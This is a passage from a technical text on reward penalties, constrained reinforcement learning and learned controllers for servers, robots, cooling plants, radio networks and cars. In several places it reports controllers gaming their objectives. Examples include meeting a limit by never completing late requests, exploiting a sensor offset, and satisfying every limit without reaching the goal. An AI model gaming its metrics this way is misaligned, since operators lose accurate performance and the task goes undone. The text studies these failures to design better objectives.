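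When the movement penalty is as high as 1.2 per move, a run that needs nine moves loses 10.8 to gain a reward of 10, so the agents score higher by staying where they are.

The conditions set no upper limit on the collision penalty λ because they assume a system without noise, in which a skilled controller never collides by accident. On the server, c had an upper limit equal to the saving divided by the risk, but that limit disappears when the risk is zero. Raising λ to 105 therefore left the best policy unchanged, and the worse result must have come from training. In a second task, where the agents had to finish as quickly as possible, a tenfold penalty again prevented collisions, but the agents took longer and more often failed to cover the landmarks. Each result comes from only three random seeds, and Ni and colleagues count a failed run in the first task as 75 moves, so failed runs may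 account for some of the extra moves.

A robot that stands still avoids most penalties on movement, a problem robot builders know well. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot of about 32 kg, in simulation. Low penalties on joint torque and speed produced unnatural movement, and high ones made the robot stand still. They explain that standing still is a good local minimum because any small change, such as a half-learned step, takes effort without moving the robot forward. *RMA* (2021) and *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describe the same behaviour in other four-legged robots.

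### Raising penalties gradually

Hwangbo and colleagues' remedy was to start with weak penalties and strengthen them as training went on. They multiplied every cost except the one for the task itself by a factor k, which starts at 0.3 and changes after each training iteration:

k_new = k^0.997

Since k is below 1, raising it to a power slightly below 1 makes it a little larger. k reaches about 0.41 after 100 iterations, 0.76 after 500 and 0.94 after 1,000. The robot first learns to follow speed commands any way it can, then learns to do so with less effort. Hwangbo and colleagues suggest choosing the starting value of k by watching whether the robot tends to stand still during the first hundred iterations.

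The finished controller worked on the real robot. It followed the same commands more accurately than the best earlier controller and used less mechanical power, averaging 78.1 W against 97.3 W. The robot was still walking when the penalties had almost reached full strength. This suggests that the penalties were not too high for walking and that the robot had stood still earlier because it failed to learn.

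Other designers use different schedules. The Solo12 project raises the factor linearly from 0 to 1. *GeCCo* (2025) ties its penalties to performance, so they start at zero and grow as the robot moves up to harder levels. Ni and colleagues tightened the limit itself. Their agents trained first with no collision rule, then with a required distance of 0.25, and finally with the full 0.3.

A schedule tied to performance works only if its test of performance is accurate. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, trained a simulated humanoid to lift one leg, using a schedule that increased the target movement whenever the average error was small enough. The schedule advanced seven times, almost exactly as fast as its rules allowed, while the robot kept both feet on the ground. The error was averaged over ten joints and the whole motion, so it stayed small even though one hip missed its target by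 59 degrees. Bora's schedule controlled difficulty, but a penalty schedule with the same test would raise the penalties on a robot that hadn't yet learned to walk. Bora recommends recording how often the test stops the schedule from advancing, since a test that never does gives no information about skill.

Engineers also need to save the schedule's position along with the controller. In Bora's project, a schedule that had raised the humanoid's top speed to 1.7 metres per second restarted at 1.0 in the next stage of training and stayed there for 2,000 iterations. If a penalty schedule restarts like this, an engineer who briefly retrains a finished controller will train it on the lenient early reward.

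A penalty's final weight matters even when it is raised gradually. In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot to walk on rough ground, raising its energy penalty over 12,000 iterations to various final weights. With higher weights, the robot saved more energy but reached less difficult terrain. It still walked at every weight they tried. With the weight they chose, it used about a quarter as much energy per metre on flat ground as it did with no energy penalty, while its average terrain level fell from 3.72 to 3.11. All the runs used the same gradual increase, so they don't show what the penalties would have done at full strength from the start.

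Some of the ability that the energy penalty removed was of little use on a real robot. On a real course with 10 cm and 20 cm platforms and a ramp, the robot trained with the penalty succeeded in four of five attempts, and the robot trained without it failed all five. The unpenalized robot had learned a bounding gait that left it airborne about a quarter of the time, and in simulation a delay of 20 milliseconds was enough to disrupt it. A lower score in simulation therefore does not prove that a penalty has made a controller too cautious.

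### Margins for prediction error

Suppose the server's controller predicts the delay at each speed, and its predictions can be wrong by 15 ms. To be safe, the designer allows only speeds with a predicted delay of 65 ms or less. This rules out the middle speed, which has a delay of 70 ms, so the server runs fast whatever the value of c. The designer could allow the middle speed again if the predictions were better, but lowering the fine would not help. The designers of a data-centre cooling controller, described in a later section, used a margin for similar reasons.

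Training can give a controller a safety margin that nobody specified. Robot builders often vary friction, weight and motor strength at random in the simulator to prepare the controller for conditions the real robot may meet. A controller that can't tell which conditions it faces has to act in a way that is tolerable in all of them, and *RMA* describes the result as over-conservative. The *RMA* controller instead estimates the conditions from the robot's last half second of movement. When the researchers switched this estimate off on a real 12 kg robot, the robot mostly stayed upright but did not move forward. It could not walk with loads above 8 kg, whereas it carried 12 kg with the estimate on.

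In simulation, a controller trained only to tolerate varied conditions covered 1.13 metres on average, compared with 1.34 for *RMA* and 1.35 for a controller given the true conditions. The difference roughly measures how much uncertainty about the conditions reduces the distance covered, but caution does not explain all of it, because the first controller also fell sooner.

### Telling the causes apart

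An engineer can begin by using the written reward to score a behaviour that does the job acceptably, such as the old control system or a simple hand-written rule, and comparing the result with the cautious controller's score. On the server with c = 10,000, this check takes one line of arithmetic. If the useful behaviour scores lower, the reward probably favours caution, and more training won't help. If it scores higher, training has failed to find it, and the engineer can start training from that behaviour or raise the penalties gradually. If a controller starts from useful behaviour and drifts back to caution, that is a reason to recheck the reward.

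A controller may be cautious because it leaves a margin for prediction error. To test this, the engineer can remove the error in the simulator, or give the controller the true values that it normally has to estimate. If the caution disappears, the error caused it, and the engineer then has to decide whether the margin is larger than the error justifies.

A controller can be too cautious because the motion it is meant to copy would make it fall. Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration, but the humanoid still would not stand on one leg. The reference motion put its centre of mass 21 cm to the side of the supporting foot, so any robot that followed it would fall. Given the large penalty for falling, keeping both feet down was the right choice. After Bora corrected the motion by leaning the supporting leg about 20 degrees, playing it back lifted the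 foot without any learning.

### Whether a realistic crash penalty stops a car from moving

A dispute about driving controllers centres on the difference between a reward that favours caution and a failure to learn. One side holds that a realistic penalty for collisions teaches the car not to move. The car crashes often early in training, so staying still earns more reward than driving at its current skill, and it never gets the practice it needs. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives well, or keep the true objective fixed and use a low collision weight as temporary shaping, raising it to its true value as the driving improves and before training ends.

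The size of a realistic penalty supports the first side. Suppose a completed 10 km trip is worth 1, staying parked is worth 0 and a crash is worth −C. Driving is worthwhile only if the chance of a crash is below 1/(1 + C). Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, cite human rates of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States and one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. For driving to be worthwhile only at those rates or better, C must be about 80,000 or 2,500 respectively. Knox and colleagues found that published driving rewards favour driving even at much higher crash rates. Even with C at 2,500, a learner that crashes on one trip in a hundred loses about 24 per trip on average, so it scores much better by staying parked.

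Much smaller penalties have already made controllers too cautious. Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, trained simulated cars to turn across traffic and to merge. A completed manoeuvre earned between 10 and 60, depending on speed, a collision was penalised by 50, and not completing earned 0. When they raised the collision penalty to 1,000, the cars often did not attempt the manoeuvre. For a manoeuvre that takes 50 steps and earns about 28, the higher penalty lowers the acceptable chance of a crash from 36% to 2.8%. A car early in training would certainly exceed 2.8%, but it is less clear whether a well-trained one would, since some of the other cars ignored the learner or sped up. The caution could therefore come from the reward or from how the cars learned.

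Tang and colleagues set the penalty back to 50 instead of raising it gradually. They then changed what the controller maximises, from the average return to the average return over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%. The controller receives that percentage as an input, so an operator can adjust its caution after training. At lower percentages, the cars waited for wider gaps, collided less and took longer.

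Cornelisse and colleagues showed that a lenient penalty can still discourage crashes. Their simulated cars earned 1 for reaching a goal and lost 0.75 for each collision or departure from the road. A run continued after a collision, so a car that crashed once and still arrived earned 0.25, more than a parked car. The cars learned to avoid crashes because arriving without one earned even more. In 10,000 new traffic scenes, 99.8% reached their goals and 0.44% collided.

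That is good evidence that a low weight doesn't produce reckless driving, but each scene lasted only nine seconds. Even if every car had travelled at 100 km/h, collisions in 0.44% of scenes would mean one about every 57 km. Some of those may have been too light to be reported to the police, but the rate is still far higher than the human figures. With a realistic collision penalty, the best policy for these cars would probably be not to drive at all.

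Gradually increasing the penalty therefore isn't enough on its own. It gets a learner past the stage where every attempt looks like a mistake, as it did for the legged robots. But Hwangbo and colleagues' penalties rose only about threefold, while a driving penalty that starts near 1 would have to rise by a factor of thousands. At that level, crashes are also so rare that a learner could complete tens of thousands of simulated trips without one, then receive a single huge penalty that is hard to learn from reliably. And if the car still crashes too often when the weight reaches its true value, parking becomes the best policy again, and further training will lead the learner back to it.

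In that last case the reward is working as intended, since an operator shouldn't release a car that crashes more often than they are willing to accept. Knox and colleagues are right that the final objective should contain the true penalty, although, as their critics point out, an untrained controller can't learn from it. The lenient stage of training also has to take place in a simulator, because early crashes on a real road would do just as much harm however lightly the reward penalized them.

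## Using explicit limits instead of penalty weights

A designer who sets a penalty has to guess how much risk the trained controller will then take. The alternative is to state the acceptable risk and let the training algorithm find the penalty. Researchers usually write such problems as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a framework that Altman set out in a 1999 book. It keeps the reward function and adds one or more cost functions, each with a limit. If J(π) is the expected return of policy π, J_C(π) is its expected total cost and d is the limit, the task is to

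maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

For the hypothetical server, the reward is minus the power in watts, the cost is 1 for a late request and 0 for an on-time one, and the limit is the operator's 2%. The designer no longer has to choose a penalty c and can drop the delay term.

The limit has to be on the same scale as the total cost. With a discount factor of 0.99, a steady 2% of late requests adds up to 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2 over a long run, so the limit d should be 2. An engineer who entered 0.02 would allow only 0.02% of requests to be late, and the server would have to run fast about 98% of the time. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) avoid this mistake in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* by measuring cost as the share of steps on which a given event happens, so the limit is a percentage.

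Without limits, there is always a best policy that takes the same action every time it reaches a given state. Roy and colleagues, citing Altman, point out that limits remove this guarantee. The server's best policy, for example, is the familiar mixture of middle speed and about 1% slow requests, which uses 74.65 W. Linear programming finds the mixture directly on a system this small, but most real systems are too large for that.

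### How training finds the penalty

The usual method combines the reward and the limit into one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

If a policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and a large enough multiplier λ can push its score as low as one likes. If the policy meets the limit, the lowest score comes from λ = 0, which leaves just J(π). So the policy whose lowest score is highest is also the solution to the original problem. For any fixed λ, maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λ × cost, since λd is a constant. The algorithm therefore alternates. It improves the controller for the current λ, then moves λ in the direction that lowers L:

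λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

Here η is a step size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned penalty for breaking the limit. The penalty rises while costs are above the limit and falls when they are below it.

Suppose η is 10, J_C is the share of late requests, and the learner always finds the best speed for the current λ. At λ = 0 the server runs slow, every request is late, and λ rises by 10 × (1 − 0.02) = 9.8 per update. After four updates λ is 39.2, which is above the 35.35 at which the slow and middle speeds tie, so the server switches to the middle speed. There, 1% of requests are late, and λ falls by 0.1 per update. When λ drops below 35.35, the server enters a cycle that repeats forever: it runs slow for one update, which raises λ to about 45, and then runs at the middle speed for the next 98 updates.

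Over a full cycle, exactly 2% of requests are late, as in the best mixture, but no single controller during training is that mixture. An engineer who stops training at a random moment will usually get the middle speed, and about one time in a hundred a controller that makes every request late. A smaller η keeps λ closer to 35.35 but doesn't stop the switching. A controller that chooses speeds at random could hold the right mixture, but because of the tie, training does not keep it there. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) addresses this problem with a method whose final controller converges, not just the average over training. Augmented Lagrangian methods add a squared penalty, which breaks the tie in favour of mixtures close to the limit.

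Units still matter during training. If the engineer records power in kilowatts and leaves η at 10, the tie moves to 0.035, and a single slow update overshoots it so far that the server runs fast. The cycle becomes one slow update, 37 fast ones and 24 at middle speed. Late requests still average 2%, but average power is about 89 W. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes the same effect and corrects for it by rescaling the two parts of each update so that reward and cost have equal influence at λ = 1. With this change, making the rewards ten times larger or smaller barely affected training.

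### What the training methods guarantee

Lagrangian methods promise to meet the limit only at the end of training. Their convergence proofs also assume that λ changes more slowly than the controller, so the algorithm may go through many controllers that break the limit before the penalty takes full effect. Stooke and colleagues traced the overshoot to the update itself, which adds up past violations. The penalty keeps growing until the violation has ended and then stays too high for a while. Their remedy borrows from the PID controllers common in industry:

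λ = max(0, K_P × excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × latest rise in cost)

The K_I term is the old update. The K_P term responds to the current violation and disappears with it, while the K_D term raises the penalty as costs climb, even before they reach the limit. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots reach goals while avoiding hazards, the K_P term damped most of the swings and kept rewards high. Speeding up the old update also removed the swings, but the penalty weight λ then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward.

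Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to keep every controller during training close to the limit. Their method, CPO, uses data from the current controller to predict how small changes would affect reward and cost. It then picks the best change that it predicts will meet the limit. They proved that the new controller's cost is at most

d + √(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²

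where δ caps the size of the change and ε measures how much the new actions alter the expected cost in the worst state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the second term is about 1,400ε. A server that is late on every request has a total cost of only 100, so on the server the guarantee is empty unless ε is below about 0.07.

In its first tests, CPO kept to the limit much more closely than its guarantee required, and almost exactly on the simpler tasks. However, *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) notes that CPO's approximations lead it to break limits, and that the extra steps it then takes to recover may not work well. Stooke and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison in which simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better. In the 2026 paper on augmented Lagrangians, the plain Lagrangian version of PPO earned the most reward on two of three robot tasks. CPO earned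 the most on the third, but its costs varied far more between runs on two of the tasks.

*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) is the largest of the recent comparisons. It covers 2,480 PPO runs on eight simulated tasks, with two limits per task and ten random seeds per setting. The plain update kept the average cost within the limit in 12 of the 16 cases and exceeded it by 11% or less in the other four. The PID update and a fixed multiplier chosen from an earlier sweep of 25 values each met the limit in 9 cases. No method was consistently best, even within a single task.

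This is a weak test of PID control, because Spoor and colleagues used the same settings for every task and set K_D to zero. But an engineer with a new plant may not have time to tune three settings, a drawback that *CSPO* (2026) also mentions. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another damped update that includes the plain and PID versions as special cases. It has so far been tested only in simulation.

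### Forbidding actions

Unlike these methods, an action mask, which is a hard constraint on actions, stops a controller from breaking a limit. If the mask removes the slow speed, the server settles on the middle speed without a multiplier and never runs slow, even early in training. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (2023) derives the exact condition under which such restrictions leave the best policy available. Removing the slow speed narrowly fails to meet this condition, because the best mixture of speeds includes a few slow requests.

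A filter extends the idea to cases where the designer can't list the harmful actions in advance. It predicts the result of each proposed action and replaces any action that would break the limit, so it is only as reliable as its predictions. Stooke and colleagues observe that limits on some harms, such as wear on a robot, may be impossible to write as rules about actions or states, in which case the controller has to learn to avoid those harms.

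Ending the run after a violation discourages the controller from breaking a limit but doesn't prevent it. In *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, one task with a temperature limit also ends the run if the controller picks zero or three chillers. The reward is 1/(W/α + 1), where W is power and α is a scaling constant. Because this is always positive, the controller loses future reward when a run ends early. Only one of the three algorithms tested learned the best policy. A mask would have removed the two forbidden choices before training began, leaving only the temperature limit to learn.

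### Withholding credit until the limits are met

A designer can also rank the limits and give no credit for saving power until the controller meets the most important ones. Musgrave, Bhattacharjee and Saha (2025), in *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management*, did this for four chillers that cool nine buildings at an Australian university. Their PPO controller sets the water flow through each chiller. It plans 24 hours ahead using a demand forecast, carries out the first step, then plans again.

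At each step, a controller that breaks any ranked limit receives only a large penalty for the highest-ranked one it breaks. It can earn a positive reward only when it breaks none of them. The ranked limits require the chillers to supply as much cooling as the buildings need and to keep the returning water between 6.56 and 14 °C. Musgrave and colleagues used expert knowledge to set the order. They chose these two limits because they were the hardest to satisfy in experiments, which doesn't necessarily make them the most important. The remaining limits are soft constraints with ordinary weights.

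Over two months, the controller used 66.49 MWh, 28% less than the 92.35 MWh used by the campus's existing rule-based control. A simpler learned controller that didn't plan ahead used 74.15 MWh. The figures for the learned controllers appear to be based on power curves fitted to the chillers' past data, so a live trial could give a different saving. Average cooling per unit of electricity rose from 8.03 to 8.81, which by itself would save only about 9%. Most of the rest probably came from no longer supplying more cooling than the buildings needed. If so, the top-ranked limit saved more energy than the power term did.

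The controller did worse on a limit that the designers enforced only through a weighted penalty. A running chiller should carry at least 20% of its rated load, and the learned controller broke this rule more often than the old one did, for short periods when demand was below 300 kW. The three large chillers are rated at 1,700 kW each, so any of them would break the rule at such loads. The small one is rated at 710 kW and could have met the rule at loads as low as 142 kW. The weight on this limit may therefore have been too low.

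On the server, a similar reward might give one point per watt saved below 100 for each request finished on time and subtract K for each late one. The slow speed scores −K, the middle speed 24.75 − 0.01K, and the fast speed 0. The slow speed loses to the middle speed even when K is zero, so the penalty can't be too low to rule it out. But the middle speed beats the fast one only if K is below 2,475, almost the same ceiling as the ordinary penalty's 2,500. The ranking applies within a single step, but rewards add up over a run, so a large penalty can still make the controller over-cautious. A controller might also break a top-ranked limit now if doing so brought enough reward later. This fits Vamplew and colleagues' point that no single number can express a strict order of priorities.

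Designers can also build the ranking into the training algorithm instead of the reward. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of test problems from operations research, includes a method that trains the controller to increase its reward while it meets its limits, and only to reduce violations when it doesn't.

### A radio network with limits on service

*SLA-Safe Energy Control for AI-Native NG-RAN Using Stability-Aware Constrained PPO* (Kumar, 2026) applies the Lagrangian method to a simulated mobile network with seven cells. Every second, the controller sets each cell to active, light sleep or deep sleep. Light sleep uses 60% of full energy and leaves 70% of capacity, while deep sleep uses 30% and leaves 35%. Three multipliers enforce limits on service violations, delay and throughput. The reward still contains three weights set by hand, for energy, service quality and switching between modes.

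Kumar trained the controller on a mix of normal and heavy traffic, and also tested it on a kind of heavy traffic that was not in the training mix. The table gives energy use, with the share of service violations in brackets.

| Controller | Normal | Heavy | New heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | 0.857 (0%) | 0.950 (0%) | 0.921 (0%) |
| Threshold rule | 0.369 (0%) | 0.858 (0%) | 0.679 (0%) |
| Rule with two thresholds | 0.355 (0.1%) | 0.950 (0%) | 0.731 (0%) |
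| PPO without limits | 0.291 (84%) | 0.802 (99.9%) | 0.719 (98%) |
| PPO, normal traffic only | 0.371 (0.04%) | 0.873 (47%) | 0.749 (44%) |
| PPO with limits, mixed traffic | 0.502 (0.7%) | 0.850 (0%) | 0.710 (0%) |

The limits changed the controller's behaviour. Without them, PPO saved energy by giving poor service most of the time. But that comparison shows only that one choice of weights failed. Training takes about 14 minutes on one processor core, so trying 25 weights on service quality would take less than six hours, and one of them might have worked as well as the multipliers.

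The paper's headline saving of 41.4% in normal traffic is relative to leaving every cell on. The simple threshold rule saved 57% without breaking any limits. The two-threshold rule, which uses one threshold for switching cells off and another for switching them back on, used less energy than the constrained controller in normal traffic, broke fewer limits and switched modes about an eighth as often. The constrained controller was therefore too cautious in normal traffic, probably because it learned poorly and not because of the limits, since a policy that was better on nearly every count existed. It did slightly better than both rules in heavy traffic. In the new heavy traffic, it used less energy than the two-threshold rule but more than the simple one.

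The controller trained only on normal traffic met its limits almost perfectly in those conditions but broke them nearly half the time when traffic grew. This further weakness arises because a multiplier can respond only to violations that occur during training.

### How a limit can fail

If no policy can meet a limit, the multiplier keeps rising. Roy and colleagues tested this by forbidding a simulated game character from touching the ground. The multiplier grew until learning broke down and performance collapsed. When they rescaled the multipliers and the weight on the main reward to sum to 1, learning remained stable, and it recovered once they replaced the impossible limit with a reasonable one. Bounded multipliers can still do harm. In Golla and colleagues' scheduler, unreachable targets overrode the operator's priorities.

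Even when a set of limits is achievable, a controller can learn to satisfy them without completing its task. With five limits, the game character learned to obey all of them but never reached its goal. Roy and colleagues fixed this by adding a limit on failure, which required the character to reach the goal in 99% of runs.

Limits on averages permit bad periods. If traffic is steady, a daily limit of 2% late requests allows every request in a period of almost half an hour to be late, if no others are. An average across training runs can also meet the limit when individual runs don't. In one of Spoor and colleagues' tasks, the plain update gave an average cost of 315 against a limit of 400, with a standard deviation of 191 over ten runs. Because costs can't be negative, a spread that large means at least one run must have broken the limit. Spoor and colleagues ask whether engineers should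 train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

A designer can set a separate limit for each hour or let the multiplier depend on the state of the system. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using a neural network to set such a multiplier makes the oscillations worse, and the network may wrongly penalise safe situations close to dangerous ones.

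A controller can exploit a limit on the wrong quantity just as easily as a reward for it. Suppose the server's limit applies to the share of completed requests that were late. A controller that never finishes a late request meets this limit, and the multiplier falls to zero while customers wait. The campus controller has a milder version of this problem. It plans with a forecast of demand, so a schedule that matches the forecast exactly can still leave the buildings too warm.

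A controller can also break explicit limits during training. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), learned multipliers gave better results than fixed penalties, but early in training the controller followed the demand for power and broke its temperature limits. On a real plant, a mask or filter would have to prevent such violations.

### Whether limits are easier to choose than weights

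Operators often know their limits already, from a contract or a safety rule, but they rarely know how many watts a late request should count for. Roy and colleagues tested how hard it is to find weights that produce a stated behaviour. Their game character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They tried seven penalties for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. With only the marker, every penalty met the requirement and many also gave good performance. With the marker and the lava, 2 of 49 combinations worked. With all three, none of the 343 did. Achiam and colleagues had similar trouble with a four-legged robot, which ignored the limit at a penalty of 1 and earned no reward at a penalty of 5.

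The grid was coarse, so working combinations of weights may have existed between the values tried. The Lagrangian method also needed rescaled multipliers and an extra limit before it could handle five requirements. Even so, an engineer would probably have struggled to find three suitable weights by hand.

Someone still has to choose the limit. Roy and colleagues concede that thresholds can be hard to set by intuition, and cite researchers who first trained a controller without limits to see what costs were typical. Percentages are easier to understand, but an operator can still pick a bad one. Spoor and colleagues found that the same change in a limit can have a large effect or almost none. In one navigation task, lowering the limit below about 20 lost much of the reward, while raising it above 20 gained little.

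The server has an even sharper bend. Tightening its limit on late requests from 2% to 1% adds 0.35 W to its power use, and tightening it from 1% to zero adds another 25 W, about 70 times as much. The multiplier reflects this difference. It settles near 35 for a limit of 2% and at 2,500 for any limit between zero and 1%. An engineer can therefore train with the operator's limit, convert the multiplier into watts per percentage point, and ask whether that much extra power is acceptable. Most operators will find it easier to answer that question than to choose a weight in advance.

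Limits are less helpful when no particular level matters. A passenger may prefer a smoother ride and a shorter trip without having a threshold for either. A designer who invents a threshold only hides the trade-off. The radio network and campus chiller designs were well suited to limits, but both still used hand-set weights for the goals that had no natural limit.

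## How controllers in real use have had their objectives set

Four teams that put learned controllers on real equipment set the objectives differently. A cooling controller had one reward term and 83 limits. A fleet of cars used a weighted sum of four terms. A search program picked the weights for a video player, and a set of network cards used a reward based on a delay target. The first three served real users, while the network cards carried test traffic.

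### One reward term and 83 limits

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller that DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane ran at two sites: a university, where a single plant cooled several buildings, and a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. In such a plant, chillers cool water that circulates through the buildings, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. The controller revised 12 settings every five minutes, including water temperatures, pump flows and the number of machines running. Hand-written rules had previously controlled these settings and remained as a fallback.

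The reward was minus the energy the plant used in each five-minute step. On its own, it would have favoured switching the plant off, because it had no term for comfort or wear. The other requirements were set as limits, 59 on the settings and 24 on sensor readings. The controller can check a limit on a setting before it acts, but whether it meets a limit on a reading, such as supply water no warmer than 45 °F, depends on what the plant, the weather and the occupants do next.

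The operators could tolerate small violations of the reading limits, which sounds like a case for penalties. But Luo and colleagues found it very hard to elicit specific penalty values. They also couldn't guarantee that future readings would stay within limits. They settled on a filter that works if its predictions are right. At each step, the controller did the following:

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that respected all the limits on settings.
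2. Ten neural networks, trained on the same data from different random starting points, predicted the plant's energy use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each limited reading would reach.
3. It discarded every combination whose predicted reading came too close to a limit. The margin was one standard deviation of the ten predictions.
4. It chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again adding one standard deviation. In 5% of steps it instead tried a promising combination that the networks disagreed about, but only from those that had passed the filter.

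Suppose the limit is 45 °F and the networks predict 44.6 °F on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The sum is 45.2, so the controller discards the combination. If more data reduces the standard deviation to 0.3, the sum is 44.9 and the controller allows the combination. As the networks' predictions converge, the controller therefore allows average predictions closer to the limit, without anyone changing a weight. But ten networks trained on readings from the same faulty sensor could converge on a wrong prediction.

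Luo and colleagues searched through combinations of settings rather than training another network to output the settings directly, partly because such a network would have needed careful tuning of the trade-offs between energy and all the limits.

### Limits that were too tight

Building managers can usually tell whether a situation is acceptable when they see it, but they had never had to list every unacceptable situation in advance, let alone write the list as inequalities. One temperature limit consisted of nested minimums and maximums involving six other quantities, some measured and some chosen by the manager.

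Several of the limits were wrong. At some steps no combination of settings passed the filter, which Luo and colleagues traced to conflicting limits. They found other mistakes by comparing the controller's decisions with those of the old rules. Several times the old rules had taken an action that the new controller would have preferred but was forbidden to take. Some limits on readings were also so tight that both the old rules and the new controller broke them. The team worked through these cases with Trane and relaxed the limits.

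No change to the reward would have fixed this over-caution, because the reward was already based only on energy savings. If a controller performs as well as its limits allow, its performance does not show whether those limits are too strict. The old rules were useful here because they had run the buildings without the new list.

A limit can also apply to the wrong quantity. The 45 °F limit on supply water applied to a sensor on the shared pipe, but each chiller regulated itself with its own sensor, which sometimes read 2 °F higher. A chiller set to 45 °F then produced water that the shared sensor measured at 43 °F. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which saved energy and brought the shared reading to exactly 45 °F.

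Luo and colleagues list this among the controller's improvements, which is right if the shared sensor was correct. If the chiller's sensor was correct instead, the water was 2 °F too warm even though the recorded readings met every limit. The controller would have behaved the same way in both cases because it had only the readings. An engineer could find out which sensor was correct with a calibrated thermometer.

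### Testing whether the model had learned what the settings do

The filter and the energy estimate both depend on the networks' predictions, but early networks predicted well without using the settings. The old rules had kept many settings constant, so a network could estimate energy use from the weather and the cooling load alone. Such a network is useless for choosing between settings, but an ordinary test of prediction error doesn't reveal this because the network is accurate on past data.

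Luo and colleagues wrote "unit tests", named after the small checks programmers run on code. Each test takes a recorded moment, changes one setting and compares the model's predicted effect with the effect that experts and past data suggest. For example, two chillers should use more power than one when the cooling load is about 200 tons (roughly 700 kW), but less when it is 800 tons. Another test moves the chillers' temperature setting half a degree up or down from 42 °F and checks the predicted change in energy. The team tested a few dozen such relationships and averaged the errors into one score, which became the main factor in deciding whether to release a new model.

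To improve that score, they cut the sensor inputs from 176 to 50 and gave different groups of predictions their own inputs, accepting that this sometimes made the ordinary prediction error worse. They also stopped training on data from the old rules, although there was about ten times as much of it, because it varied too little to separate the effect of one setting from another.

A hand-written rule set the number of chillers, and the learned model set everything else. A chiller must not switch on or off more than once every two hours, so the controller should stop one only if the others can handle the cooling load for that long. The model's horizon was only 15 minutes, too short to determine this.

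### Alternate days for three months

At each site, Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the new controller and the old rules for three months, because comparing one summer's energy bill with the next would mostly have reflected differences in weather. Since a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran once every two weeks on each day of the week. The researchers dropped the first two hours after each handover, grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, and compared the two controllers only within the same group.

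The new controller used about 9% less energy than the old rules at one site and 13% less at the other, and stayed within the limits on readings about as often. Trane had tuned the old rules beforehand, so the savings at a typical plant might be larger. Savings were highest in cool weather and at low load. When the machines ran close to full capacity, the controller had fewer choices to make.

The comparison is a fair test of the whole project, but it can't isolate the effect of the objective. The team fixed software during the test and retrained the model daily. Savings grew over time, and Luo and colleagues suggest that more data, the fixes or the autumn weather could explain the increase. They had no time to run versions with individual parts removed, so nobody knows how much extra energy the safety margin used or whether well-chosen penalties would have done as well. They also infer that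 occupants stayed comfortable because the plant met its limits, but that inference is reliable only if the limits reflect comfort well.

The controller had several safeguards. The building's own software checked each command and could change it. If the controller broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount, or found no allowed action, the plant went back to the old rules until a person at Trane switched the controller back on. Either company could also turn the controller off if it was uncomfortable with a recommendation.

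The team lacked a simulator. Several of its members later helped build the one in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, which could let engineers check a change before it reaches a building. Luo and colleagues' other main concern was the engineering work each new site required, much of it spent on writing down and correcting limits. Musgrave, Bhattacharjee and Saha took a different approach to the same problem in 2025 by ranking the limits for their campus chillers, but they still relied on experts to choose the ranking.

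### Cars that could save fuel by stopping

The 100-car highway test mentioned earlier took place on Interstate 24 near Nashville in November 2022, according to *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024). It was meant to reduce stop-and-go waves, in which dense traffic brakes and restarts for no visible reason, wasting fuel. A car that keeps a larger gap can brake less when the traffic ahead slows, so the drivers behind it brake less too.

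The natural reward would be the fuel economy of all the vehicles at the end of a run, but a single score at the end is hard to learn from. Jang and colleagues instead scored fuel use at every step, for the automated car and a line of simulated human drivers behind it. Under this reward, the automated car could save the most fuel by stopping, which would hold up everyone behind. This exploit closely resembles that of the car on the ramp in Pan and colleagues' simulation, but Jang and colleagues anticipated it and added penalties for large gaps.

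Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the weights for one of the project's two designs, in which the controller sets the car's acceleration directly:

r = −0.06 × (average fuel use) − 0.02 × (acceleration)² − 0.6 × (gap out of range) − 0.005 × (time gap)

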